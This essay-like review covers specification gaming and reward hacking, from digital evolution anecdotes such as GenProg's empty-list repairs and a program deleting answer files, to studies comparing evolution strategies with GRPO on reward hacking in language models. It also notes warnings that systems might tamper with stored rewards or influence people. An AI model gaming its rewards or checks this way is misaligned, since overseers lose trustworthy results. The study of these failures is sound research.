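### From mailing lists to a journal

Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic sent a call for anecdotes to digital evolution mailing lists and received 90 submissions. They chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, and everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, making 53 authors in all. The collection came out in 2018, and the journal Artificial Life published it in 2020.

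"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" gives several reasons why so few of these stories had been published before. Surprise is subjective, and many scientists think it has no place in a paper. The odd results also tended to get in the way of the question under study. And journals expect researchers to report the final, successful experiment as if it were the only one, so people who know the field only from its papers rarely learn of the failures.

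Most of the accounts are first-hand, which is the collection's main strength. Adrian Thompson is not a co-author, though, and the description of his chip makes it sound more sensitive to temperature than he reported.

### Four kinds of surprise

The 32 anecdotes stand under 27 headings, since some headings cover several cases, and the organisers sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Headings | One of the cases |
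|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 5 | An optical system with a lens more than 20 metres thick |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | A game player that won by crashing its opponents |
| Exceeded experimenter expectations | 8 | A program that counted its steps along a trail |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | Programs that doubled their own genomes |

The design with the thick lens met every formal requirement and outperformed two earlier solutions by a factor of two. Nobody had thought to limit the lens's thickness. Marc Schoenauer had a similar experience when he used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions. His best-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which an expert dismissed at once. In both cases the score left out something that specialists took for granted.

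The game player came from a 1997 class at the University of Texas, where students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an infinite board. One student's evolved network could play on extremely distant squares. When it did, the opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and forfeited.

The step counter evolved in a program that had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where the trail ended. The researchers expected even the best program to overshoot by one step and incur a small penalty. In one run, a program counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end. This solved the problem as set, but a fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of another length.

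Only 11 of the 27 headings concern flawed scores or bugs. The signalling robots are in the category for exceeded expectations, which the organisers count as legitimate solutions. That placement makes sense because a robot that kept its food to itself was doing what the individual score rewarded.

### Repairs that passed the tests

GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving altered versions of it. The user supplies a program and a set of tests, and each version's fitness is the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. In another project, a limit on processor use led to programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time.

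A third experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched files containing the right answers. Perfect scores suddenly appeared throughout the population, although the programs were still clearly broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. Every program scored perfectly once the files were gone, so the deletion gave the program responsible little advantage over the others, and selection explains less of this case than it seems to.

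Lehman and colleagues write that changing the score or forbidding certain actions eventually produced properly repaired programs in all these cases. GenProg did much worse on a larger set of bugs. Its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software, but *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only two defects. For 37 of the 55, no patch gave the right output on the test inputs. GenProg had accepted these patches because some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. Of the 110 patches that gave the right outputs, 104 amounted to removing part of what the program did.

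These figures include the denominator that the anecdotes lack. For 50 of the 105 defects, GenProg found no patch that passed the tests. For 53 of the other 55 (96%), it found patches that passed, but none were correct. Most of these patches were deletions too dull for anyone to have submitted to a collection of surprises.

They also suggest that evolution was not the main cause, because weak tests let bad patches through whatever search produced them. An unrepaired program usually failed just one test, so there were no partial improvements for selection to reward. A rival system that searched at random reportedly found patches faster than GenProg. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality. Kali found patches that gave the right outputs on the tests for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18, and correct patches for three, compared with GenProg's two.

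Qi and colleagues also corrected and strengthened the tests, then repeated the GenProg runs that had produced incorrect patches. GenProg found no patches this time. This may be partly because it could make only a limited range of changes. Another system's range included correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only three of those patches were within GenProg's range. As with Krcah's jumping creatures, the intended solution was much harder to reach than a false one.

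### Food, then poison, then food

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks to study why they forget old skills when they learn new ones. The networks' connections could change during a simulated lifetime. Each network repeatedly encountered several kinds of food and poison and received a reward or punishment for what it ate. The researchers changed which items were edible in every generation, so networks could not inherit this information and had to learn it during their lifetimes.

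Some of the best networks had almost no connections and did not use most of their sensory inputs. The items always alternated between food and poison, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its most recent result. The problem went away once the researchers randomised the order.

The trick could even score higher than learning which items were food. Suppose there are eight kinds of item. A perfect learner that ignores the order must guess the first time it sees each kind, so it makes four mistakes on average. A network that alternates its choices can make a mistake only on the first item. In random order, the next item is equally likely to be food or poison, so the same network does no better than chance. The fitness function counted correct choices accurately, but a regularity in the data let networks choose correctly without the learning that the researchers wanted to study.

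### Resemblances to living things

The soft robots that Nick Cheney and his colleagues evolved also developed animal-like gaits. One robot crawled like an inchworm, using two regions of muscle that contracted in opposition, much as the biceps and triceps do. Another had stiff material inside long, thin limbs, like bone, and moved somewhat like a galloping horse. Cheney's team had supplied the materials, including the two kinds of muscle and both stiff and soft support, but their arrangement evolved.

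In Avida, the system of self-copying programs that Ofria used, some populations ended up with genomes about twice as long as the original 50 instructions. The ancestor copied itself in a loop, one instruction at a time, and checked after each copy whether it had reached the end. A mutation put a second copy instruction into the loop, so the check came after every two copies. In a genome of 51 instructions, the program checks after copy 50, which is too early, and after copy 52, when it has passed the end and begun again. The check first coincides with the end of the genome at copy 102, when the program has copied everything twice. With an even number of instructions, it would have stopped normally. Genomes sometimes double in nature too, but through other mechanisms.

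Richard Lenski and his colleagues used Avida to study how complex features evolve. The hardest task they rewarded was determining whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half of the populations evolved this ability, in programs that used 17 to 43 instructions for it. Some of the mutations along the way were harmful, and two halved fitness, but they set up a later mutation that completed the function.

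Other parallels came from side effects of mutation. When researchers evolve program code, the programs often fill up with instructions that do nothing. Suppose a program has 20 working instructions and each child receives one random mutation. Every mutation hits working code and usually damages it. If the program also carries 180 instructions that do nothing, nine mutations in ten have no effect, so it leaves many more intact offspring. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution has its own "agenda", meaning that selection favours programs that survive copying as well as programs that score highly. In one of Krcah's systems, mutation could shrink a body part but never delete it, and a swimming creature kept a tiny, useless fin on its back, like a vestigial organ.

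Two cases came from Aevol, a simulation with genomes modelled on those of bacteria. In one, populations with higher mutation rates evolved smaller genomes, as microbes do. Even the non-coding part of the genome shrank, which no model had predicted. In the other, individuals secreted a molecule that helped their neighbours, and the researchers then increased the fitness penalty for producing it. Most populations soon lost the genes for it. A few kept them, often because the genes overlapped with others essential for survival, so a mutation that stopped secretion would also have damaged an essential gene.

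A biologist would recognise most of these solutions, so they count against calling evolved solutions alien in general. But they resemble inchworms and microbes rather than human thought, so they are not evidence of a human-like bias. The selection of stories also matters, because a robot that gallops like a horse makes a good anecdote, and few people would submit a story about one that resembled no animal.

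### Five per cent or fifty

Nobody knows how many experiments the 90 submissions came from, so the list of 32 cases can't show how common exploits are. If researchers had run 10,000 experiments, there would be 500 exploits at a rate of 5% and 5,000 at a rate of 50%. Either number is far more than 32, and the list might look the same in both cases.

The number of submissions does not settle the matter either. If N is the number of experiments, p the share that produced a surprise and r the chance that someone remembered the surprise and sent it in, the expected number of submissions is

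N · p · r.

With N = 10,000 and 90 submissions, p · r is 0.009. That fits a p of 5% if people reported 18% of surprises, and a p of 50% if they reported 1.8%. Both reporting rates are believable for a call on mailing lists, so we can conclude only that p was at least 0.9%, and even this depends on the invented figure of 10,000.

The collection does not help estimate how often odd results occur, because the organisers were looking for the best stories. The accounts also usually omit the number of runs in which nothing odd happened. Nobody seems to have carried out the survey that Lehman and colleagues proposed.

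They also warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was predictable once one knows about it. Alternating food and poison looks like an obvious mistake after someone has pointed it out. Hindsight can also affect the storyteller, who may remember an experiment years later as neater than it was.

Future experimenters can still learn what to look for from anecdotes that describe a mechanism others can check, such as the alternating food. The cases also came from many laboratories with different software and tasks, so no single faulty simulator can account for them all.

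### What the collection's authors concluded

Lehman and colleagues conclude that the "diversity and abundance" of the examples suggests that surprise is common in digital evolution. The diversity supports the view that surprises can happen in many settings, but the abundance is weaker evidence that they are common, as the calculation shows. Lehman and colleagues may well be right about the frequency, but their evidence would then be the decades many of them had spent in the field rather than the list of examples.

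*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* also calls evolution inherently creative, meaning that it produces things that are both original and effective. The paper says explicitly that evolution lacks human foresight and intention. A table or a gait can be creative in this sense even if no one thought of it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* presents its cases as concrete examples, relevant to AI safety, of how hard it is to predict the behaviour that an incentive will produce. It advises experimenters to look for loopholes as an adversary would, and suggests that digital evolution could be a good training ground for people who design rewards. Its lesson is about the gap between what experimenters want and what they measure, and it does not argue that evolved agents have values, alien or otherwise.

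### From fitness functions to specification gaming

In April 2018, a month after the preprint appeared, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged several lists that AI safety researchers had been compiling into one list of about 30 examples of "specification gaming". This is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving its purpose. A later copy, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries. About 25 involve evolution, and many of the others involve reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

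The later copy credits 14 entries to Lehman and colleagues, who had classed seven as misspecified fitness functions and seven as unintended debugging. None comes from the 16 headings on unexpected but valid solutions and parallels with biology. The list's purpose explains this, but someone who knew digital evolution only from the list would think it mostly goes wrong. The robots that concealed food are also missing, although they are among the few cases with good counts.

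Some entries also omit or change details that matter for the argument. The entry on Ofria's programs ends when they evade his test a second time and leaves out his final fix, which worked. The entry on NERO omits that the robots walked around walls once the developers had fixed the bug. Without knowing about these fixes, a reader cannot judge whether an exploit came from one faulty set-up or from a pressure that would have led to others. The entry on alternating food describes an experiment on learning within a lifetime as a task of classifying images of mushrooms.

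DeepMind's article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presented the problem as one of reinforcement learning and did not mention evolution. Its main example is an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The agent's reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the block over. The article's example of a simulator bug is a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, a case that appears in the list under "Evolved creatures".

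Krakovna and colleagues also added arguments that the collection had not made. They see simulator exploits as the result of a designer's false assumption, and designers can make false assumptions about the real world too, even though it has no simulator bugs. For example, a system that manages traffic could exploit a security flaw in the road network's software if its designers had assumed there was none. The researchers also warn that a real-world system might tamper with the computer that stores its reward, or influence people to want things that are easier to provide.

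Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. An unexpected solution is welcome if the specification is right, as when DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts. The researchers place that move and the flipped block on one spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. On this view, a strange solution alone is not evidence of bad motives.

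Later works cite the list for broader statements. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites it to support the claim that "many" reinforcement learning agents with hand-written rewards learn to exploit them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical overview, describes it as dozens of cases from robotics, simulation and reinforcement learning. Both statements are true if they refer to the number of cases. But the list can't support a claim that a large share of agents behave this way, because, like the sources of its stories, it doesn't give the total from which the cases were drawn.

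### Attempts to count

Some later researchers have counted flawed reward functions instead of exploits. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in 19 publications on self-driving cars and found that several kinds of design flaw were widespread. A flawed reward function makes an exploit possible, but a given agent may never find it.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote that reward hacking had been widely observed but not systematically studied. They built four environments with deliberately misspecified rewards and trained agents of differing capability in them. The more capable agents often scored higher on the misspecified reward while doing worse at the real task, and sometimes behaviour changed abruptly once capability passed a threshold. This kind of experiment measures what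 makes exploitation more likely, but not how often it happens in ordinary projects.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure the rate of reward hacking, in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They recorded 15,247 training episodes in 15 environments and wrote six automatic detectors for different kinds of reward hacking. Experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes. Measured against those labels, the detectors caught 81.7% of the hacking, and 21.6% of their alarms were false. For the other 13,091 episodes, they counted an episode as hacking if at least three detectors agreed, a method they admit is circular.

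The overall rate Shihab and colleagues report would be hard to apply elsewhere in any case. They designed three of the 15 environments to provoke hacking, so the rate depends partly on how many such environments they included. One detector used a threshold that about a tenth of its training episodes would exceed, regardless of how many involved tampering. The rate also counts episodes, each a single attempt at a task, so one agent that repeats the same trick a thousand times is counted a thousand times.

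Studies of language models have a similar difficulty. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) examined two experiments in which models gamed their tasks or rewrote their own rewards. It concluded that neither showed how readily models would do so without the experimenters' special training or prompts.

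## Evolution and gradient training on comparable tasks, from 2018

Agents trained by reinforcement learning also find exploits, and Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming includes many of them. But the list cannot show whether evolution finds more loopholes than other methods, or different ones, because its entries come from different tasks. To learn that, researchers have to use two search methods to optimize the same score.

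They can now do this with large neural networks, partly because of evolution strategies (ES), a method that trains a network using only random variation and scores.

### How evolution strategies climb a score

ES begins with a single network. In each round, the computer makes several copies, adds random noise to every weight in each copy, and scores them all. It then moves the original weights towards the copies that scored best. With N copies, the rule is

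new θ = θ + α · (R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N) / (Nσ).

Here θ stands for the weights, α for the step size and σ for the amount of noise. Each ε is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and R is the score of the copy whose weights are θ + σε.

Suppose a network has one weight, the noise scale is 0.1, and two copies with perturbations of +1 and −1 score 5 and 3. The average of score times perturbation is (5 − 3)/2 = 1, and dividing by the noise scale gives 10. This is the slope of the score, which rises by 2 when the weight increases by 0.2. With a step size of 0.001, the weight goes up by 0.01.

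When the score is not a straight line, ES climbs a smoothed version of it:

F_σ(θ) = average of F(θ + σε) over all possible ε.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) states this result, which can be derived in a few steps. The chance of drawing a copy with weight x is proportional to exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²), and F_σ is the average of F(x) over such draws. Moving θ changes the chances but not the scores F(x). The derivative of each chance with respect to θ is that chance times (x − θ)/σ², and this factor equals ε/σ because x = θ + σε. The slope of F_σ is therefore the average of F(θ + σε) · ε/σ, which the ES rule estimates from N samples.

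ES only loosely resembles the loop that breeds walking robots. The computer deletes every copy once its score has gone into the average, so none survives or has offspring. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning*, which revived the method in 2017, compares it to simple hill-climbing along a few random directions. In the same year, Xingwen Zhang, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley found that ES with a large enough population came close to ordinary gradient descent on a network with about three million weights. So a test of ES against gradient training compares two ways of estimating a slope, and its result may not apply to breeding circuits or creatures.

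### Loopholes found by both methods

In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, at the University of Freiburg, used an older form of ES, which ranks the copies and averages only the best ones, to train networks to play Atari games. One of the games was *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours and moves on to the next level after changing them all.

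One of their networks completed the first level and then hopped around seemingly at random. The game did not advance, but the cubes began to blink and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. The previous record was about 24,000. The researchers had not known of the bug and could not say what triggered it. The network did not trigger it reliably, and got a low score in 22 of 30 test games with different starting conditions.

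Another network found a trick within the rules. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the trick again and again.

OpenAI trained its 2019 hide-and-seek agents with gradient-based reinforcement learning. Two teams played in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders gained a point whenever none of them was in view and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' reward was the reverse. After millions of games, seekers were climbing onto boxes and riding them over the hiders' walls. This worked because the simulator let an agent gripping a box push itself along even when its feet were off the floor. Hiders learned to force ramps out through the arena walls. Some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into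 a wall at the right angle. Some of Karl Sims's jumping creatures had gained height in a similar way, by knocking two of their own corners together.

A gradient method and an evolutionary one, 25 years apart, both exploited badly calculated collisions to throw a body upwards. Many teams had trained players on *Q\*bert* by reinforcement learning without reporting the bug that an evolved network exploited. This is only weak evidence that evolution is better at finding bugs, because it rests on one lucky network and nobody gave the two methods the same number of attempts.

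*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians using Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, describes reward hacking as common in both reinforcement learning and evolutionary systems. One user found that AlphaEvolve, which evolves programs, had defined a new type of list with its own meaning of "length". Evolution is only partly responsible for this result, because a language model writes AlphaEvolve's mutations.

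### Short answers from language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported a case where the two methods differed. The paper was first posted in September 2025, revised in February 2026, and later appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They used ES to fine-tune already trained language models, adjusting all of the models' billions of weights with only 30 copies per round. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for much smaller networks.

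The main comparison was with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and GRPO compares each response's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights along a computed gradient to make the words in the better responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the KL divergence, which is zero if the two models give every word the same probability.

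One task was Countdown, in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. ES did best on all seven models Qiu and colleagues tried. It raised Qwen-2.5-3B's accuracy from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best form of reinforcement learning reached 43.8%.

The evidence on reward hacking comes from a different task, in which they fine-tuned one model with seven billion weights to give short answers. For a response y to a question whose shortest correct answer is s, the reward was

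R = −|length of y − length of s|.

The reward depended only on length. For the prompt "Name one primary color", the stored answer was "Red", so "Red", "Cat" and "@#%" would all have earned the maximum. One of the two training questions asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. The stored answer was "No", so a model that answered "Yes", as the premises require, would have lost a point for the extra letter.

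Qiu and colleagues trained each model four times from different random seeds and tested it on eight other simple questions. They rescaled the reward so that 1 is perfect and 0 means an answer 2,000 characters off.

| Method | Setting | Mean reward | KL divergence | Nonsense answers seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No penalty | 0.867 | 0.861 | Yes |
| GRPO | Penalty 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Yes |
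| GRPO | Penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.591 | No |
| GRPO | Penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.384 | No |
| ES | Noise 0.001 | 0.889 | 0.274 | No |
| ES | Noise 0.0015 | 0.919 | 0.813 | No |

GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when it had little or no penalty for straying from the original model. ES never did, according to Qiu and colleagues, even though it had no such penalty. The results from ES also varied much less between seeds.

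They did not report how often GRPO's models hacked the reward, and they left those models out of the averages, so the table compares ES only with the GRPO models that did not hack it. At a reward of 0.919, answers were still about 160 characters too long on average, so neither method came close to the limit. A slightly higher penalty was enough to stop GRPO's nonsense output, and it did not lower the reward.

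The experiment was also a mild test, because a string of symbols received no more reward than a correct short answer. It therefore showed each method's inductive bias, meaning which of two equally rewarded solutions the method tended to reach. It didn't test whether ES would avoid an exploit that yielded more reward than the intended solution, as the bug in *Q\*bert* did.

Qiu and colleagues have a stake in the result, since all nine worked at Cognizant AI Lab, as staff or interns, and the lab is building a research programme on ES. The lab calls the work "groundbreaking" in *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026), where it also announces four further papers and lists resistance to reward hacking among the method's core advantages. One of the nine, Risto Miikkulainen, has studied evolved neural networks since the 1990s, including work on the robot arm that swung itself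 round without its main motor.

### Would smoothing hide an exploit?

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to ES rewarding the average performance of many networks with similar weights. An exploit that works only at one precise setting of the weights scores poorly on that average because the nearby networks can't use it.

Suppose an exploit scores 10 while a certain weight stays within a range 0.02 wide, and zero just outside it. A broad plateau of legitimate solutions elsewhere scores 1. With a noise scale of 0.1, a randomly perturbed copy of a network centred on the exploit lands inside the range about 8% of the time, so the smoothed score there is 10 × 0.08 = 0.8, and ES favours the plateau. With a noise scale of 0.01, a copy lands inside the range about 68% of the time, which raises the smoothed score to 6.8, so ES favours the exploit.

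The example depends heavily on the assumed width and location of the exploit. If the exploit is 0.026 wide instead of 0.02, its smoothed score is slightly above 1. If it lies in the middle of the honest plateau, the copies that miss it still score 1, and the average there is 0.8 + 0.92 = 1.72, so ES would settle on the exploit. Smoothing helps only when an exploit is both narrow and surrounded by failure.

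Nobody has shown that reward hacks in language models are narrow in this way. A 2018 study led by Joel Lehman, using a network of nearly 167,000 weights, found that ES produced solutions more robust to random changes in the weights than a method that followed the unsmoothed slope. That supports the idea that ES favours broad regions, but it doesn't show that exploits are narrow. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies* doubted that hacks are more brittle in general. The commenter argued that reward hacking isn't a natural category for the network, so there is little reason for all hacks to share a simple property such as sensitivity to noise. Qiu and colleagues themselves describe smoothing as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

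The same discussion included a case in which one of 1,000 copies hits an exploit worth 100 and the rest score 1. The lucky copy would pull the weights towards itself more than any other, making the next round more likely to hit the exploit again. Standardising the scores limits this pull. Qiu and colleagues subtract the average score and divide by the standard deviation, so a single high score among N otherwise equal scores always becomes √(N − 1). With 30 copies that is 5.4, whether the exploit is worth 10 or 10,000. But GRPO standardises rewards within each group in the same way, so standardisation can't account for the difference between the two methods.

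Another explanation, separate from smoothing, is how each method chooses words. GRPO draws each word at random from the model's probabilities, and Qiu and colleagues point out that this gives every position in a response a chance to produce a hack. If a model has a 0.1% chance, at each of 200 positions, of ending its response with a meaningless symbol, then 18% of its responses will end early, and a group of 30 will almost certainly include at least one. Because that response is shorter, it receives a higher reward and GRPO makes it more likely. In the ES runs, each copy always chose its most probable word, so a symbol with a 0.1% chance would never have appeared unless the noise in the weights first made it the most probable choice.

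*Q\*bert* is also evidence against relying on ES to avoid exploits. The exploit worked in eight of 30 games and scored nearly a million points each time, so the average was more than 250,000, over ten times the previous record. An exploit that usually fails can still score far more on average than normal play.

### Reruns with other baselines

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) soon repeated part of the comparison in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They compared the methods on two small models and four tasks, using Qiu and colleagues' code for ES and a different implementation of GRPO. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper describes the gaps as 3 to 4 percentage points, but for one model on Countdown, ES reached 15.2% and GRPO 37.6%.

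That model, Llama-3.2-1B, also appears in the original study, where ES reached 16.8% and the best form of reinforcement learning reached 14.9%. The two laboratories' results are close for ES but differ by more than 20 points for GRPO. Some of that gap may come from how they measured accuracy, since the Berkeley figures are peaks during training. But the gap also suggests that the ranking of the two methods depends a good deal on how well each team set up GRPO, and the same could be true of how often GRPO leads to reward hacking.

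Abdi and colleagues also found that ES damaged abilities the model already had. As they trained a model on Countdown with ES, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by about 10%, and it kept falling after performance on Countdown had stopped improving. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. ES also moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO did.

Much of that movement is probably chance. With the settings that Qiu and colleagues used for Countdown, each round shifts a typical weight by about 0.0005/√30, or 0.00009, even if the weight has no effect on the score. Over 500 rounds, these random steps add up to a typical shift of 0.00009 × √500, or 0.002, which is twice the noise added to each copy. Qiu and colleagues found that the weight changes in most of their Countdown models closely resembled a random walk. GRPO, by contrast, left about 95% of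 the weights practically unchanged.

Ba and colleagues disputed that moving the weights a long way causes forgetting. When they kept only the larger changes that ES had made to the weights, the model still performed well on the new task, which suggests that most of the drift had little effect. With suitable training settings, the models also kept most of their other abilities. They think the earlier forgetting came from overfitting to a small training set, which had 200 examples in the Berkeley study.

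GRPO and ES also changed a model's range of answers differently. GRPO raised the chance of a correct answer in a single attempt more than ES did. But in 15 of 18 comparisons on models trained with school mathematics problems, it lowered the chance of finding a correct answer in 16 or 32 attempts below its level before training. GRPO had concentrated the model's answers on a few kinds of solution. ES raised the average chance of success both for one attempt and for many.

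Their explanation starts from the variety among the copies. If two copies solve a problem 90% and 10% of the time and each tries once, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 91%. If both copies solve it 50% of the time, the probability is only 75%, although the average ability is the same. Ba and colleagues then work out conditions under which the updated model keeps some of this advantage.

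The same arithmetic applies to exploits. If "solving" means finding a bug, a varied population is more likely to find it, which would make ES better at exploration but worse at avoiding loopholes. Experiments would have to show whether that outweighs the effect of smoothing. Abdi and colleagues did not test for reward hacking, and Ba and colleagues studied other properties of ES, so the finding that ES leads to less reward hacking appears to rest on the short-answer experiment alone.

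### Networks bred by people

Two networks can behave identically and still differ inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley (2025) compared pairs of small networks that drew the same picture. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A Picbreeder network takes a point's coordinates and returns its brightness or colour, and running it for every point produces the image. Visitors picked the images they liked from a page of mutated ones, and those became the parents of the next page. Over many generations and several visitors, one lineage led to a skull, another to a butterfly and another to an apple.

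Kumar and colleagues trained a second network by gradient descent to reproduce each finished image, pixel by pixel, until the two pictures looked practically the same. They then changed single weights in both networks. In the bred skull network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. In the gradient-trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning.

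They call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network handles something unified, such as the symmetry of the face, in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that features that should be independent, such as the mouth and the eyes, change together.

Here the bred network, not the gradient-trained one, seems to have internal parts that match human concepts, which is the opposite of what people might expect if only evolution produced alien designs. But the two networks differed in much more than the use of gradients. Picbreeder's networks started small and grew, and people chose every parent. Nobody set out to breed a skull, whereas the gradient-trained network had the finished skull as its target from the beginning.

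Visitors could produce this order just by choosing pictures they like, without looking at the networks' weights. A network whose mutations widen the mouth or tilt the head has more offspring that visitors want to keep than one whose mutations mostly scramble the picture, so its line is more likely to continue. Choosing by appearance would therefore also favor networks that vary in ways people find meaningful.

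An earlier experiment also suggests that the fixed target is part of the cause. In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley used finished Picbreeder images as targets for the same kind of evolutionary algorithm, with an automatic score instead of human choice. They reported that the algorithm had great difficulty finding the images again, and that its networks were less well organised than the originals. If evolution with a fixed target also produces tangled networks, gradients cannot be the whole explanation. The experiment would still not show whether Picbreeder's networks were better organised because people chose the images or because there was no target.

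Stanley helped create Picbreeder, and he and Lehman have argued for years that fixed objectives often get in the way of discovery, so the finding fits views they already held. It also comes from only a few tiny networks, and Kumar and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis about large models.

### Signalling learned by trial and error

The robots in Lausanne evolved to share or hide information depending on whether they shared genes and whether they were scored individually or as a group. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) studied a signalling problem from the same branch of biology, using agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than evolution.

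They used the Sir Philip Sidney game, which the biologist John Maynard Smith devised to explain honest signals. One player has water, and the other may or may not be thirsty. The second player can send a signal, which reduces its own reward, and the first then decides whether to give up the water. The first player survives for certain if it keeps the water and with probability U if it gives it away. Without water, the second player dies if it is thirsty and survives with probability V if it isn't. Each player's reward is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness.

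Giving the water away earns the donor U + r, whether or not the other player is thirsty. Keeping it earns 1 if the other player is thirsty and 1 + rV if not. With U = 0.8, r = 0.5 and V = 0.2, giving earns 1.3, while keeping earns 1 or 1.1. The donor should therefore give the water in either case, and a signal would be a waste. If V is 0.8, keeping the water from a player who isn't thirsty earns 1.4, so the donor would benefit from knowing whether the other player is thirsty.

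Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi trained the players with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the reward from each action and updates it after every round. In most cases the players learned to give without a signal, whereas Maynard Smith had predicted honest signalling. Fewer runs reached this outcome when the payoffs for giving and keeping were close. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, Steven Hamblin and Peter Hurd had obtained a similar result with a genetic algorithm, which selects and mutates strategies.

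Two different search methods led to much the same behaviour under the same kind of payoffs, which suggests that the payoffs were responsible, but the evidence is modest. In the runs that Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi present, the second player was either always thirsty or never thirsty, so the donor could not have learned anything new from a signal. The players' interests also largely agreed, because the researchers had written relatedness into the reward. The experiment therefore does not test whether learning agents would come to mislead one another as the unrelated robots did.

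### Telling the score apart from the search

To separate the effect of a flawed score from that of the search method, researchers would need to vary only the method, keeping the score, starting network, permitted changes and number of trials the same, and count exploits over many runs. If both methods reached the same exploit at similar rates and a corrected score removed it, the flawed score would be the better explanation. If one method reached it far more often, the search method would also be part of the cause.

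*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) uses a set-up with some of these features. It compares reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search that used the same reward function but evolved a population of written strategies instead of making gradient updates. In each round, the search combined two strategies, mutated the result and kept the highest scorers. However, a language model did the combining and mutating, so the two methods probably shared much of their inductive bias.

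*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that a flawed reward alone does not explain reward hacking, which arises when the search's updates turn away from the direction in which the model had been learning. In its experiments, the direction stayed steady in clean runs and turned sharply in runs where the model hacked the reward. But discovering an exploit could also cause a sharp turn, since the model then has something new to learn.

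More direct tests are possible for the short-answer experiment. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested measuring how the reward changes near solutions that hack it. Researchers could add ES-sized noise to the weights of a GRPO model that writes symbols and an honest model with the same score, and see whose average reward falls further. They could also start ES from the model that writes symbols. If the model went back to writing words, that would support the smoothing explanation. If it kept writing symbols, the exploit would be stable under ES and merely hard for ES to find. Running ES with words sampled from the model's probabilities would show how much of ES's good behaviour came from always choosing the most probable word.

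## The argument over whether evolution is a guide to AI training, from 2022

Qiu and colleagues could compare evolution with gradient training because they gave both methods the same models and rewards. Writers on AI safety have argued far more about human evolution, which nobody can rerun. They disagree about whether it is any guide to the minds that AI training will produce.

Much of this argument took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss AI risk. The participants mostly write about people and animals, but their claims about genomes, scores and breeders can be checked against the programs and robots of digital evolution.

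### Rerunning human evolution

In 2022 a LessWrong post proposed a fallback for people who expect that attempts to give an AI human values will fail. Human evolution has produced human values once, so developers might get something close to them by imitating the process.

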